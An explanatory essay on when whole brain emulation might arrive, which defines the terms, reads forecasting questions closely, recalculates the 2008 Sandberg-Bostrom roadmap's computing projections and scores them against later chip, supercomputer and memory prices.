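# When whole brain emulation might arrive, and whether it could come before human-level AI

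## What is being forecast, and what would count as it happening

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a copy of a brain on a computer. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model, which should behave essentially as the original does. Science fiction writers usually call this uploading. Nobody has managed it for any animal, not even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Forecasters want to know when a human emulation will arrive, and whether it will arrive before human-level AI (AI that matches people across most cognitive work) built by some other route.

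Published forecasts of when human brain emulation will arrive differ by decades, partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they use the same name for different events. Most of the vocabulary for distinguishing those events comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap written after a May 2007 workshop hosted by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

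### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outward behaviour, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal chain of causes behind that behaviour, at some chosen level of description.

They define the difference between simulation and emulation formally. A brain has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for inputs I, and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X(t), rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F also equals f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model with the wrong inner workings can therefore simulate the brain well, given a suitable G, without emulating it.

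No model of a brain could meet the strict standard for long, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the model's error only has to stay below the brain's own noise. An emulated person would then do things the original might have done, but not necessarily what the original did. This makes it harder to judge whether emulation has been achieved, since a mismatch on a single choice wouldn't show that it had failed.

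*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If a user asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory trace or report that it had none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

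Having enough neurons does not make a model an emulation either. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, five to ten times too few. The model has enough neurons to meet Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of "whole brain", which requires at least 90% of the target brain's neurons, but it is still a simulation.

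### What has to work, and at what level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom divide emulation into three capabilities: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model. Scanning means preserving a brain, cutting it into pieces and imaging all of it finely enough to see the smallest parts that matter. To translate the scan, software has to correct distortions in the images, trace neurons from one image to the next, find the synapses, identify cell types and set the numbers that govern how each part behaves. Running the model takes memory, processing power, a simulated body and perhaps an environment for that body to act in.

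Later authors divide the task differently. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) lists the simulated body and environment as a fourth technology. Zanichelli and colleagues add recordings of activity in living brains to the connectome (the map of neurons and the synapses between them), because nobody can yet reliably predict how neurons will behave from structure alone. A forecaster who expects this to become possible can imagine emulating a brain from a very good post-mortem scan. Otherwise, the forecast also has to allow time for developing a way to record billions of living neurons, or some substitute.

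The list does not include a theory of how the whole brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an inventory of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, could be enough, even if the people running the emulation never learned how the parts produce intelligence together. They concede that researchers need some understanding of function to know which data to collect.

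How small the parts must be is an open question. The roadmap ranks the possibilities on an eleven-level scale, adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at the workshop.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Functional areas and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Neurons or groups of neurons, by average activity |
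| 4 | Spiking neural network | Adds the firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Adds protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds how proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds the internal geometry of the cell |
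| 10 | Single molecules | Adds the position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Models further down the table need less theory but more computing power. In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was levels 4 to 6, with a scanning resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others suggested that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, even if mature ones could mostly run at 4 or 5. Fiala thought that capturing one individual's brain would require at least level 4, and more likely level 6 or finer.

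That is thin evidence, since it samples opinion at only one meeting, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail as unresolved seventeen years later. The choice of level also greatly affects how much computation is needed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on emulation and AI safety, estimates that modeling a neuron with several electrical compartments (level 5) takes roughly 100 times the computation of modeling a simple point neuron (level 4).

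### AI that copies no particular brain

De novo AI is machine intelligence that engineers design or train without copying a particular brain. Today this mostly means machine learning, including large language models, which Schons compares to aeroplanes that fly without feathers or flapping wings. Designers of neuromorphic AI borrow circuits or learning rules from the brain but don't emulate any individual brain. If a neuromorphic system reached human level first, that would count as AI arriving before emulation, however much neuroscience went into the design.

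The border matters because work towards emulation keeps producing results that AI developers can use. Sandberg and Bostrom list neuromorphic engineering based on partial results among the benefits of the research. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that this spillover is dangerous because any partial understanding of the brain powerful enough to matter will probably be used in AI development. If so, faster progress in neuroscience does not necessarily make emulation more likely to come first.

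The term "digital twin" makes emulation and simulation even harder to tell apart. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses it for a recreation of a single brain that could still learn and adapt, which is close to an emulation. In The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), a news report from November, the twin is a model that scientists hope to train on data they will collect over five years, which would make it a simulation. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* summarises a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, which reserves the term for a model of one living person that is updated with new measurements of that person. The reviewers expect to build such twins from sparse microscopic maps, statistics and whole-brain imaging,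 without mapping every synapse. Such a twin would represent an individual but would probably fall short of emulating that person's brain.

### Four events that share the name

A generic human brain model would show the full range of typical human behaviour and learning without being a copy of any particular person. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many individuals to get enough coverage. His optimistic date for a human emulation, the late 2040s with error bars of decades, is for a generic model.

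A model with frozen synapses is easier to build. In a living brain, synapses change strength over a fraction of a second to hours, and they form and disappear over days to weeks. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a model without these changes may behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but cannot learn or form memories. It could still meet Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for a "functional brain emulation", which covers basic activity such as a waking state or slow-wave sleep, but not their criterion for a generic human emulation, which includes the full capacity to learn.

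It is not always clear which of these a published date refers to. The memo treats Schons's late-2040s estimate as a date for a frozen model, but Schons lists plasticity, the rewiring that results from activity, among the components of any viable emulation. The same date can therefore be read as a forecast for either of two events that may be many years apart.

An emulation of one identifiable person has to resemble that person's brain more closely than it resembles any other, and keep most of the person's memories and skills. How much later it would arrive than a generic emulation depends on the route. If researchers build a generic model from pooled data, they will still have to scan one entire brain down to its synapses. If they start from such a scan, as the roadmap envisages, they will already have the wiring, which holds much of what makes the model individual. *Will whole brain emulation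 matter for the AI transition?* similarly suggests that most differences between people are probably in the wiring, and that the field could plausibly do most of the work of finding the rules by which neurons change only once. However, small errors in those rules would matter much more here than in a generic model. The memo compares the result to chronic drug exposure, with the person still recognisable but their learning, emotions and personality changed.

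A further milestone is an emulation that runs in real time at an affordable price. The Fudan model ran at 1/120 of real time, so its five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, and a person emulated at that speed would need four months to live through a day. By the memo's estimate, a real-time human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 processors comparable to Nvidia's H100 and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The central estimate is $40,000, compared with $200 for an hour of a senior knowledge worker's time, so the price would have to fall 200-fold to match. If computing became ten times cheaper every five years, a rate chosen only for illustration, that would take between 11 and 12 years. If it became ten times cheaper every decade, it would take 23. The first emulation could also be affordable in real time from the start, if difficulties with scanning or neuroscience delayed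 it until computing was cheap enough.

### Two forecasting questions, read closely

Metaculus is a website where people post probabilities on questions with stated rules for settling the answer. The answer to its question 372, *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, is Yes if somebody creates a "viable (functioning, lasting, sane, etc.)" emulated human, by direct simulation of the connectome, before another form of human-level digital intelligence exists. A frozen model that fell apart within minutes would hardly count as lasting. An emulation of nobody in particular would seem to qualify, as would one that was very slow and extremely expensive. The other form of intelligence can be any digital entity, including neuromorphic AI, that equals or surpasses "most or all core human cognitive capabilities". AI could match most of these capabilities years before it matches all of them, and whoever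 settles the question will have to choose which threshold applies.

The question resolves as Ambiguous if neither emulation nor human-level AI has appeared before 1 January 2060. Forecasters are therefore estimating the chance that emulation comes first, given that at least one of the two arrives before 2060. If the first emulation ran in 2075 and human-level AI never arrived, the question would still have resolved as Ambiguous, even though emulation came first.

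Question 2813, Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), is about the date of the first emulation, whether or not advanced AI comes first. Someone who expects advanced AI to build an emulation in the 2040s can give an early date here and a probability near zero on question 372 without contradiction. "In full" excludes a model of one brain region. The title alone does not specify whose brain must be emulated, how long the emulation must run or whether it must learn, so quoting only the community's estimate, which falls in the 2070s, leaves the event partly defined. Price is covered separately in Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, where the forecasters' range for one hour of subjective time ran from about $90 to $236,000.

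The prediction-market question *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed* has a 2040 deadline. It counts only a technology that has captured at least 90% of a human brain's synapses, neurons and glia (its main non-neuronal cells) and that preserves memory and personality. A forecaster could reasonably consider this much less likely by 2040 than a model of a generic human brain.

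### What a usable forecast specifies

Many dates for emulation also carry an unstated "if". Sandberg and Bostrom assume that somewhere between the atom and the whole brain there is a scale below which the details stop affecting behaviour above it. If no such scale exists, they accept that emulation is infeasible. The chance of emulation by year *t* is therefore

P(by *t*) = P(feasible) × P(by *t*, given feasible).

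Suppose someone thinks emulation is 80% likely to be feasible and, if it is, gives 2070 as the median date for its arrival. They should then give only a 40% chance of its arriving by 2070. If they put feasibility below 50%, they would have no overall median date, because they would think emulation will probably never arrive.

Forecasts also depend on what they assume about AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that human emulation is decades away, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) does not come first. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* assumes that it does, so averaging the two kinds of answer would be a mistake.

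A forecast that other people can use, and later score, needs to state:

- the event, meaning a generic human brain or one identifiable person, and the test that would show success;
- the fidelity, including the level of detail, whether the model learns, and how long it must go on behaving normally;
- the speed, as a fraction or multiple of real time;
- the cost, both of making the first emulation and of running it for an hour;
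- whether the date is conditional on emulation being feasible at all, and on human-level AI having arrived or not.

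## Projecting a date from computing trends: the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate dates for only two of the things an emulation needs, the memory to hold the model and the processing power to run it in real time. They argue that computing is the easiest part to extrapolate because a mass market pays for better computers whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. Few researchers work on the parts that only emulation needs, and that work gets little outside money.

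Each of the roadmap's projected dates is the year when a fixed sum of money would buy enough computing for a human brain model at a given level of detail, if computers keep getting cheaper at their past rate. A real-time emulation on that budget could come sooner only if someone found a cheaper way to compute it, and could come much later if the scanning or neuroscience is not ready.

### From a level of detail to a year

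The calculation starts with a level on the roadmap's eleven-level scale. At level 4, a spiking neural network, the model includes about 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections between them. Because the connections far outnumber the neurons, they determine how much computing power the model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that each connection is updated 1,000 times per simulated second, and that each update takes 10 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point). Multiplying these two figures by the number of connections gives the required speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. The last step is to find the year in which $1 million buys that speed. The memory calculation works the same way, using 8 bytes per connection.

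| Level | Processing needed (FLOPS) | Year, commodity prices | Year, supercomputer prices | Memory needed (terabytes) | Year, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, analog network population | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | 50 | by 2008 |
| 4, spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 8,000 | 2019 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 10,000 | 2019 |
| 6, metabolome | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 10^6 | 2029 |
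| 7, proteome | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 | 10^7 | 2034 |
| 8, states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 | 10^8 | 2038 |

These published figures all assume a budget of $1 million. Processing is the tighter constraint at levels 5 and 6. It is a mistake to quote 2029 as the roadmap's date for a level 6 emulation, because that date is for memory alone, and the processing would not be affordable until 2044 or 2087.

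The processing figures are rough, and some don't follow from their inputs. At level 4, 10^15 connections times 10 operations times 1,000 updates is 10^19, ten times the published total. At level 5, the model divides each neuron into about 10^4 compartments (short stretches of the cell with their own voltages), or 10^15 in all. The total of 10^22 assumes 1,000 operations per compartment for each of 10,000 time steps a second. But the roadmap gives 1,000 operations as the requirement for a whole millisecond, which contains ten steps, so the total should be 10^21.

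A tenfold error is tolerable here, since it moves a date by 6.4 years at commodity prices and 3.7 years at supercomputer prices, and Sandberg and Bostrom call their own counts debatable. A larger error could mislead more. In an appendix, they estimate that a compartment model of the whole brain needs only 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPS, because they treat the computation needed to simulate a millisecond as enough for a full second. Anyone who used that figure would date the model to 2043 at commodity prices, 25 years earlier than the main table does.

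Two simulations described in the roadmap can be used to check its totals. In 2006 researchers ran 22 million six-compartment neurons with 11 billion synapses on a machine with a nominal speed of 11.5 trillion FLOPS, and one second of brain activity took 5,942 seconds. Scaling this to 10^15 synapses in real time gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOPS, within a factor of two of the level 5 figure. The following year another team ran 8 million much simpler spiking neurons, with 6,300 synapses each, on 4,096 processors of an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer at a tenth of real-time speed. At the peak speed listed for that type of machine, the same scaling gives about 2 × 10^18 FLOPS, twice the level 4 figure. Programs rarely reach a machine's peak speed, so the true requirements could be somewhat lower. The totals still look about right for the kinds of models people were running then, but this check doesn't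 show whether such models are good enough to emulate a brain.

### The two price trends

The roadmap has two sets of processing dates because Sandberg and Bostrom were unsure which computers to extrapolate from.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* fits a curve to John C. McCallum's historical data on the price and speed of commodity computers, the kind anyone can buy off the shelf. The number of instructions per second that a dollar bought had risen tenfold every 5.6 years. The roadmap calls the time a technology takes to improve tenfold its "decade time". Floating-point speed had grown a little more slowly than instruction speed, and allowing for this lengthens the decade time to 6.4 years.

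For supercomputers, Sandberg and Bostrom used the Top500, a list of the world's 500 fastest machines. Speed on the list rose tenfold every 3.7 years between 1993 and 2008, largely because builders kept adding processors. The list doesn't include prices, so they took one machine with a known price, Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which ran at about one petaflops (10^15 FLOPS) in 2008 and cost about $100 million. They then assumed that speed per dollar would grow as fast as speed had.

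That assumption is doubtful. If buyers were also spending more on each machine, speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed, and the supercomputer dates are too early. The roadmap reports that William Nordhaus, who compiled a history of computer performance, observed that supercomputers seemed to lag behind commodity machines in performance per dollar.

### Working out the level 4 date by hand

The two trends can be written as formulas, where t is the year and one MFLOPS is a million FLOPS:

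Commodity: MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88(t − 2007)/5.6)

Supercomputer: MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7)

A level 4 model needs 10^18 FLOPS. If $1 million is to buy that, each dollar has to buy 10^12 FLOPS, which is 10^6 MFLOPS. At commodity prices this happens in

t = 2007 + (5.6/0.88) × log10(10^6/2.33) = 2007 + 6.36 × 5.63 = 2042.8.

Dropping the fraction from the formula's result gives 2042, the published year. The results for level 5 (2068.3) and level 6 (2087.4) match the published years in the same way.

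The supercomputer formula does not reproduce its column:

t = 2008 + 3.7 × log10(10^6/10.26) = 2008 + 3.7 × 4.99 = 2026.5.

The published year is 2019. The 7.4-year difference is two decade times, or a factor of 100 in price, and the formula and the published year differ by the same factor at every level from 3 to 10. The published years fit a starting point of one petaflops for $1 million in 2008, but the only petaflops machine Sandberg and Bostrom price cost about $100 million that year. The clearest example is level 3, which needs 10^15 FLOPS and is dated 2008, with a footnote citing Roadrunner.

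The error is easier to see with a larger budget. For a "Manhattan project" spending $1 billion, Sandberg and Bostrom say to subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates. That moves 2019 back to 2008, the year they published, so $1 billion should already have bought enough computing for a level 4 emulation of a human brain. At Roadrunner's price, it would have bought about 10^16 FLOPS, one per cent of the requirement.

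The roadmap also gives a formula for the speed of the slowest machine on the Top500, which would cost around $10 million, but does not use it in the table. In the printed units, the world's 500th fastest computer would perform only nine million operations a second, so the figure must be in MFLOPS. With that correction, the formula reaches 10^18 FLOPS late in 2027, close to the recalculated 2026, although it assumes a bigger budget.

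The simplest repair is to treat the published supercomputer column as a set of dates for a $100 million computer. The two formulas then give these years, with fractions dropped:

| Level | Commodity, $1 million | Commodity, $1 billion | Supercomputer, $1 million | Supercomputer, $100 million | Supercomputer, $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2042 | 2023 | 2026 | 2019 | 2015 |
| 5 | 2068 | 2049 | 2041 | 2033 | 2030 |
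| 6 | 2087 | 2068 | 2052 | 2044 | 2041 |

One possible defence of the original dates is that specialised hardware will make up the missing factor of 100. Sandberg and Bostrom think custom-built machines could improve on ordinary supercomputer prices by at least one or two orders of magnitude, and cite a climate-modelling study that found 24- to 34-fold savings. They also mention a debate over whether consumer graphics chips already cost about 20 cents per billion FLOPS, which would make them roughly 500 times cheaper than Roadrunner for the same speed. But they present these as possible further gains, and their formula doesn't include them.

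### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

The choice of level affects the date more than the budget does. Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million brings the date forward by 19.1 years at commodity prices or 11.1 years at supercomputer prices. Moving from level 4 to level 5 requires 10,000 times as much computing and pushes the date back by 25 or 15 years, which more than offsets the gain from the larger budget. Moving to level 6 adds another 19 or 11 years. The workshop's consensus was levels 4 to 6, so people who agreed with it could still differ by 45 years over the commodity date.

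Part of the gap between levels 4 and 5 comes from the arithmetic errors in the published totals. The roadmap's own inputs give 10^19 FLOPS for level 4 and 10^21 for level 5. That is a factor of only 100, which would shrink the gap to 13 years at commodity prices or 7 at supercomputer prices.

Sandberg and Bostrom also collected other people's estimates of the brain's computing capacity. Kurzweil's 1999 figure was 2 × 10^16 FLOPS, from 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second. Tuszynski's 2006 figure was 10^28 FLOPS, based on the assumption that microtubules, part of a cell's skeleton, also do computation. The commodity formula gives 2032 for the first figure and 2106 for the second.

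The price trend is uncertain too. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted the commodity data in 20-year stretches, the time for instructions per dollar to increase tenfold ranged from 3.5 to 8.7 years. With those two values, the formula gives dates from 2029 to 2062 for level 4 and from 2045 to 2102 for level 5.

Running the emulation at a thousandth of real time would bring the dates forward by as many years as multiplying the budget by a thousand. Simpler equations could also bring them forward. A neuron model that Izhikevich published in 2003 reproduces 21 features of real neurons' firing with 13 operations per millisecond, whereas the classic Hodgkin-Huxley equations need 1,200 operations to reproduce 19. If the simpler model were good enough for emulation, it would save about 12 years at commodity prices or 7 at supercomputer prices. That depends on whether the biophysics it leaves out affects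 how networks of neurons behave, which nobody knew in 2008.

Physical limits could push the dates back. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 study by DeBenedictis, who expected heat to become the main obstacle for massively parallel computers and estimated that they would eventually reach between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOPS. A level 4 model fits within that range, but the published requirement for level 5 is ten times its upper end. DeBenedictis also thought that a dollar a year could eventually pay for 5 to 8 trillion FLOPS, including running costs. At that price, a level 4 model would cost less than $200,000 a year, but a level 5 model would cost between $1.25 billion and $2 billion a year. If computing had stalled there, the projected dates for running a level 5 model on a $1 million computer would have been wrong.

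Sandberg and Bostrom did not expect the computing trend to stall. It had already continued through the changes from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and they list several technologies that might replace today's semiconductors, including superconducting and optical circuits. They thought the trend was more likely to end because demand weakened or factories became too expensive. This is a reasonable argument that progress would continue in some form, but it only weakly supports the commodity date for level 5, which requires progress to continue at the same rate for another 60 years.

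Counting operations also leaves out the time spent moving data. The amount of memory a dollar buys had been rising tenfold every 4.8 years, while access times took 18.9 years to improve tenfold. A brain model has to update most of its contents at every step, so it could have enough processors and memory and still run slowly. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest using more processors, each with its own memory, but their dates don't account for the problem.

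### The mid-century conclusion

Sandberg and Bostrom reach what they call a rough conclusion that, if electrophysiological models (level 5) are enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so the same budget would be enough to emulate its brain 11 or 19 years sooner.

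The mid-century date for human emulation still holds after correcting the error in the supercomputer column, since the corrected year for level 5 is 2041 even with a budget of $1 million. At commodity prices, it holds only for a project spending about $1 billion, which would reach level 5 in 2049. If emulation needs level 6, the computing power would arrive after mid-century at commodity prices even with $1 billion, and two years after mid-century with a $1 million supercomputer.

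The conclusion also depends on treating the date when computers become powerful enough as the date when emulation arrives, which is correct only if everything else is ready by then. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back, so this shortcut was consistent with their other views. They give no probability for the mid-century date.

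### What has no date

Sandberg and Bostrom believed that electron microscopes were already sharp enough for a level 5 model and that the difficulty lay in handling a whole brain. They thought a microscope with 1,000 beams, each recording a million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, was reachable within ten years, by about 2018. A human brain at the workshop's preferred resolution has about 1.1 × 10^21 voxels. Imaging them all at full resolution would take 1,000 such microscopes about 35 years, or under four years if only a tenth needed it. Slicing the brain beforehand would take another 3.5 years with 1,000 cutting machines, each ten times faster than the 2008 prototype. The scanning chapter gives almost no dates and no costs in dollars, and it does not estimate when anyone might build all this equipment.

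Software would then have to trace the neurons through the images. People tracing cell membranes by hand in 2008 took one to two hours per cubic micrometre. At that rate, a whole human brain would take at least 160 billion years of unbroken work. Sandberg and Bostrom expected automatic tracing to succeed, because image processing was a mature field with many other uses, but gave no date. They projected that $1 million would buy enough storage for a complete set of compressed brain images by 2043. An emulation project might never need that much storage, since it could process each batch of images and then discard it.

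The most important omission is functional inference, working out from the scanned structure and chemistry of neurons and synapses how they behave. Without it, researchers could have a complete wiring diagram and a fast enough computer and still not know what numbers to put in the model. Sandberg and Bostrom call functional inference the hardest and least understood problem in interpreting a scan.

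The evidence at the time was mixed. The shape of a synapse often shows whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. But some synapses are "silent", meaning they lack the receptors needed to pass on a signal, and under an electron microscope they look just like working ones. A scan would have to detect the receptors as well, perhaps by staining the same slices repeatedly for different molecules. Evidence also conflicted on whether the shape of a common type of cortical neuron predicts its firing pattern.

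Sandberg and Bostrom did have a rate to extrapolate for one small part of the neuroscience. Biologists were matching seven or eight "orphan" receptors a year to the chemicals that activate them. At that rate, they would match all the known orphans in about 20 years and find around 50 new signalling chemicals. That would help complete the list of the brain's parts, but a model also requires data on how strongly each chemical acts, and on which cells. Sandberg and Bostrom propose testing whether a scan can supply this kind of information by scanning a piece of nervous system whose behaviour researchers already know and trying to recover that behaviour from the images. They give no year by which anyone might succeed.

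## Scoring the roadmap against what has happened since

Most of the roadmap's dates are still in the future, but a few have passed, and enough time has gone by to check the price trends behind all of them. Here a projection counts as met if the stated budget was enough to buy the stated capability by the stated year, and as missed if that year has passed and the budget was not enough.

### What a dollar of computing buys

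Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies bought in large numbers in 2023 and 2024, can perform 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second. At a typical price of about $30,000, that is some 2,200 MFLOPS per dollar. Zanichelli and colleagues report that El Capitan, an American government supercomputer, runs at 1.74 exaflops (1.74 × 10^18 FLOPS), and they give $600 million as a typical supercomputer price. At that price, El Capitan would provide 2,900 MFLOPS per dollar.

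The roadmap's formulas use 2007 dollars. American consumer prices rose by about half between 2007 and 2024, so comparing the roadmap's figures with 2024 prices means raising them by about half.

| Hardware | Precision | MFLOPS per dollar, 2024 | MFLOPS per 2007 dollar | Against commodity formula (1,100) | Against supercomputer formula (217,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 32-bit | 2,200 | 3,400 | 3 times higher | 64 times lower |
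| El Capitan | 64-bit | 2,900 | 4,400 | 4 times higher | 49 times lower |
| H100 chip | 16-bit | 33,000 | 50,000 | 46 times higher | 4 times lower |

The commodity formula has predicted well. Sandberg and Bostrom regarded it as a lower bound, and at 32 or 64 bits it was about three years too pessimistic. The supercomputer formula was about seven years too optimistic by 2024. The H100 row makes the hardware look slightly cheaper than it is, because it leaves out the servers, networking and storage that El Capitan's price includes.

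The supercomputer formula was too optimistic about both speed and cost. If speed had risen tenfold every 3.7 years after Roadrunner, as the formula predicted, $100 million would have bought 22 exaflops in 2024. El Capitan is 12 times slower than that and cost about six times as much, so it delivers about 75 times less speed per dollar than predicted, before adjusting for inflation. Between Roadrunner and El Capitan, speed per dollar rose tenfold roughly every six years, close to the commodity rate of 6.4 years. Builders kept making faster machines partly by spending more on each one. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned that energy, cooling and space might soon limit the growth in the number of processors.

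### How precision changes the verdict

At 16 bits the H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, which is 15 times its 32-bit speed and within a factor of four or five of the speed the supercomputer formula predicts. Chip designers have put much of their effort into low-precision arithmetic because it is accurate enough for AI models. The 16-bit comparison is generous, since the roadmap's supercomputer trend is based on Linpack, a benchmark that uses 64-bit numbers.

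A brain model probably couldn't use 16-bit numbers throughout. If a program stores a neuron's voltage as −65 millivolts, the neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 0.0625 millivolts away, so any change smaller than about 0.03 millivolts is lost to rounding. A voltage drifting by 0.2 millivolts per millisecond changes by only 0.02 millivolts in a 0.1-millisecond time step, so the stored value would never change. Programmers can avoid this by storing the difference from the resting voltage, or by keeping running totals at 32 bits. The H100 also reaches its top 16-bit speed only when multiplying dense blocks of numbers, whereas the connections in a brain are sparse and irregular.

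Consumer graphics cards complicate the comparison further because their speed depends heavily on numerical precision. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599 with a 32-bit speed of about 83 trillion FLOPS. That is 52,000 MFLOPS per dollar, about half of what the supercomputer formula gives for that date. At 64 bits the card is 64 times slower, which is close to what the commodity formula gives.

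But consumer cards were already cheap in 2008. The price Sandberg and Bostrom mention for them, 20 cents per billion FLOPS, equals 5,000 MFLOPS per dollar. The RTX 4090 improved on that only tenfold in 14 years, and its successor in 2025 offered about the same speed per dollar at list price. Graphics cards therefore give a better starting point than Roadrunner, but their speed per dollar has still improved more slowly than the 3.7-year trend.

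### What a dollar of memory buys

The roadmap's memory projection did much worse. Buying 8,000 terabytes for $1 million would require a price of 12.5 cents a gigabyte. Ordinary memory modules sold for roughly $3 to $4 a gigabyte in 2019, so that much memory would have cost $24 million to $32 million.

The projection implies a starting price of about $24 a gigabyte in 2008. At the roadmap's rate of tenfold every 4.8 years, the price should have fallen almost 200-fold by 2019. It fell about sevenfold, or tenfold every 13 years. Prices then rose steeply from late 2025 as AI data centres took up supply, and in early 2026 a gigabyte cost more than in 2019. At a rough early-2026 price of $10 a gigabyte, 8,000 terabytes would cost $80 million.

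Memory has also grown more slowly than processing speed in supercomputers. Zanichelli and colleagues find that El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing speed of Japan's 2004 Earth Simulator but only 540 times the memory. El Capitan cost $600 million and has 5.4 petabytes (5,400 terabytes) of fast memory, less than the roadmap expected $1 million to buy five years earlier.

Data transfer has also lagged behind processing, as Sandberg and Bostrom warned it might. Every two years, processing speed has tripled, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips has grown 1.4-fold.

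### The dates that have come due

The table scores the roadmap's processing and memory dates using these prices. It uses the requirements as published, including those with arithmetic slips, and treats budgets as 2007 dollars where that matters.

| Projection | Year | Requirement | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 human, $1 million, commodity | 2023 | 10^15 FLOPS | 15 H100s supply it for about $450,000 | Met |
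| Level 4 mouse, $1 million, commodity | 2023 | 10^15 FLOPS | The same 15 chips supply it | Met |
| Level 4 human, $1 billion, commodity | 2023 | 10^18 FLOPS | The Frontier supercomputer passed it in 2022 for about $600 million | Met |
| Level 3 human, $1 million, supercomputer | 2008 | 10^15 FLOPS | It cost about $100 million | Missed |
| Level 4 human, $1 million, supercomputer | 2019 | 10^18 FLOPS | $1 million bought under 0.5% of it even in 2024 | Missed |
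| Level 4 human, $100 million, supercomputer (repaired reading) | 2019 | 10^18 FLOPS | El Capitan's price gives 44% of it in 2024 | Missed |
| Level 4 human, $1 million, supercomputer formula recalculated | 2026 | 10^18 FLOPS | H100 prices give 0.3% of it | Missed |
| Level 4 human, memory for $1 million | 2019 | 8,000 terabytes | $1 million bought about 300 | Missed |
| Level 5 human, memory for $1 million | 2019 | 10,000 terabytes | $1 million bought about 300 | Missed |
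| Level 4 human, $1 million, commodity | 2042 | 10^18 FLOPS | On course for about 2040 | Not yet due |
| Level 5 human, $1 million, commodity | 2068 | 10^22 FLOPS | On course for about 2065 | Not yet due |

Three dates were met, six were missed and two are not yet due. Several rows test the same price trend, so the pattern matters more than the count. Every commodity processing date that has come due was met, and every supercomputer and memory date was missed. The 2026 row would still be a miss at lower precision, since 16-bit arithmetic on H100s would raise the 0.3% only to about 5%.

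The "on course" dates assume that 32-bit speed per dollar keeps rising tenfold every 6.4 years from the H100's 2024 level. If 16-bit arithmetic proved good enough, $1 million would buy enough processing for a level 4 model in about 2032. The roadmap's commodity column is therefore the better starting point today. Its memory dates need to be replaced entirely. The next memory date, 2029 for a million terabytes at $1 million, would require a price of a tenth of a cent per gigabyte.

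The requirements could be wrong as well as the prices. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a website accompanying a longer report, estimates that a human-scale simulation would need about 10 exaflops and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Ten exaflops matches the roadmap's level 4 total once the roadmap's arithmetic is corrected. The memory estimate is an eighth to a third of the roadmap's, but even one petabyte would have cost at least $3 million in 2019.

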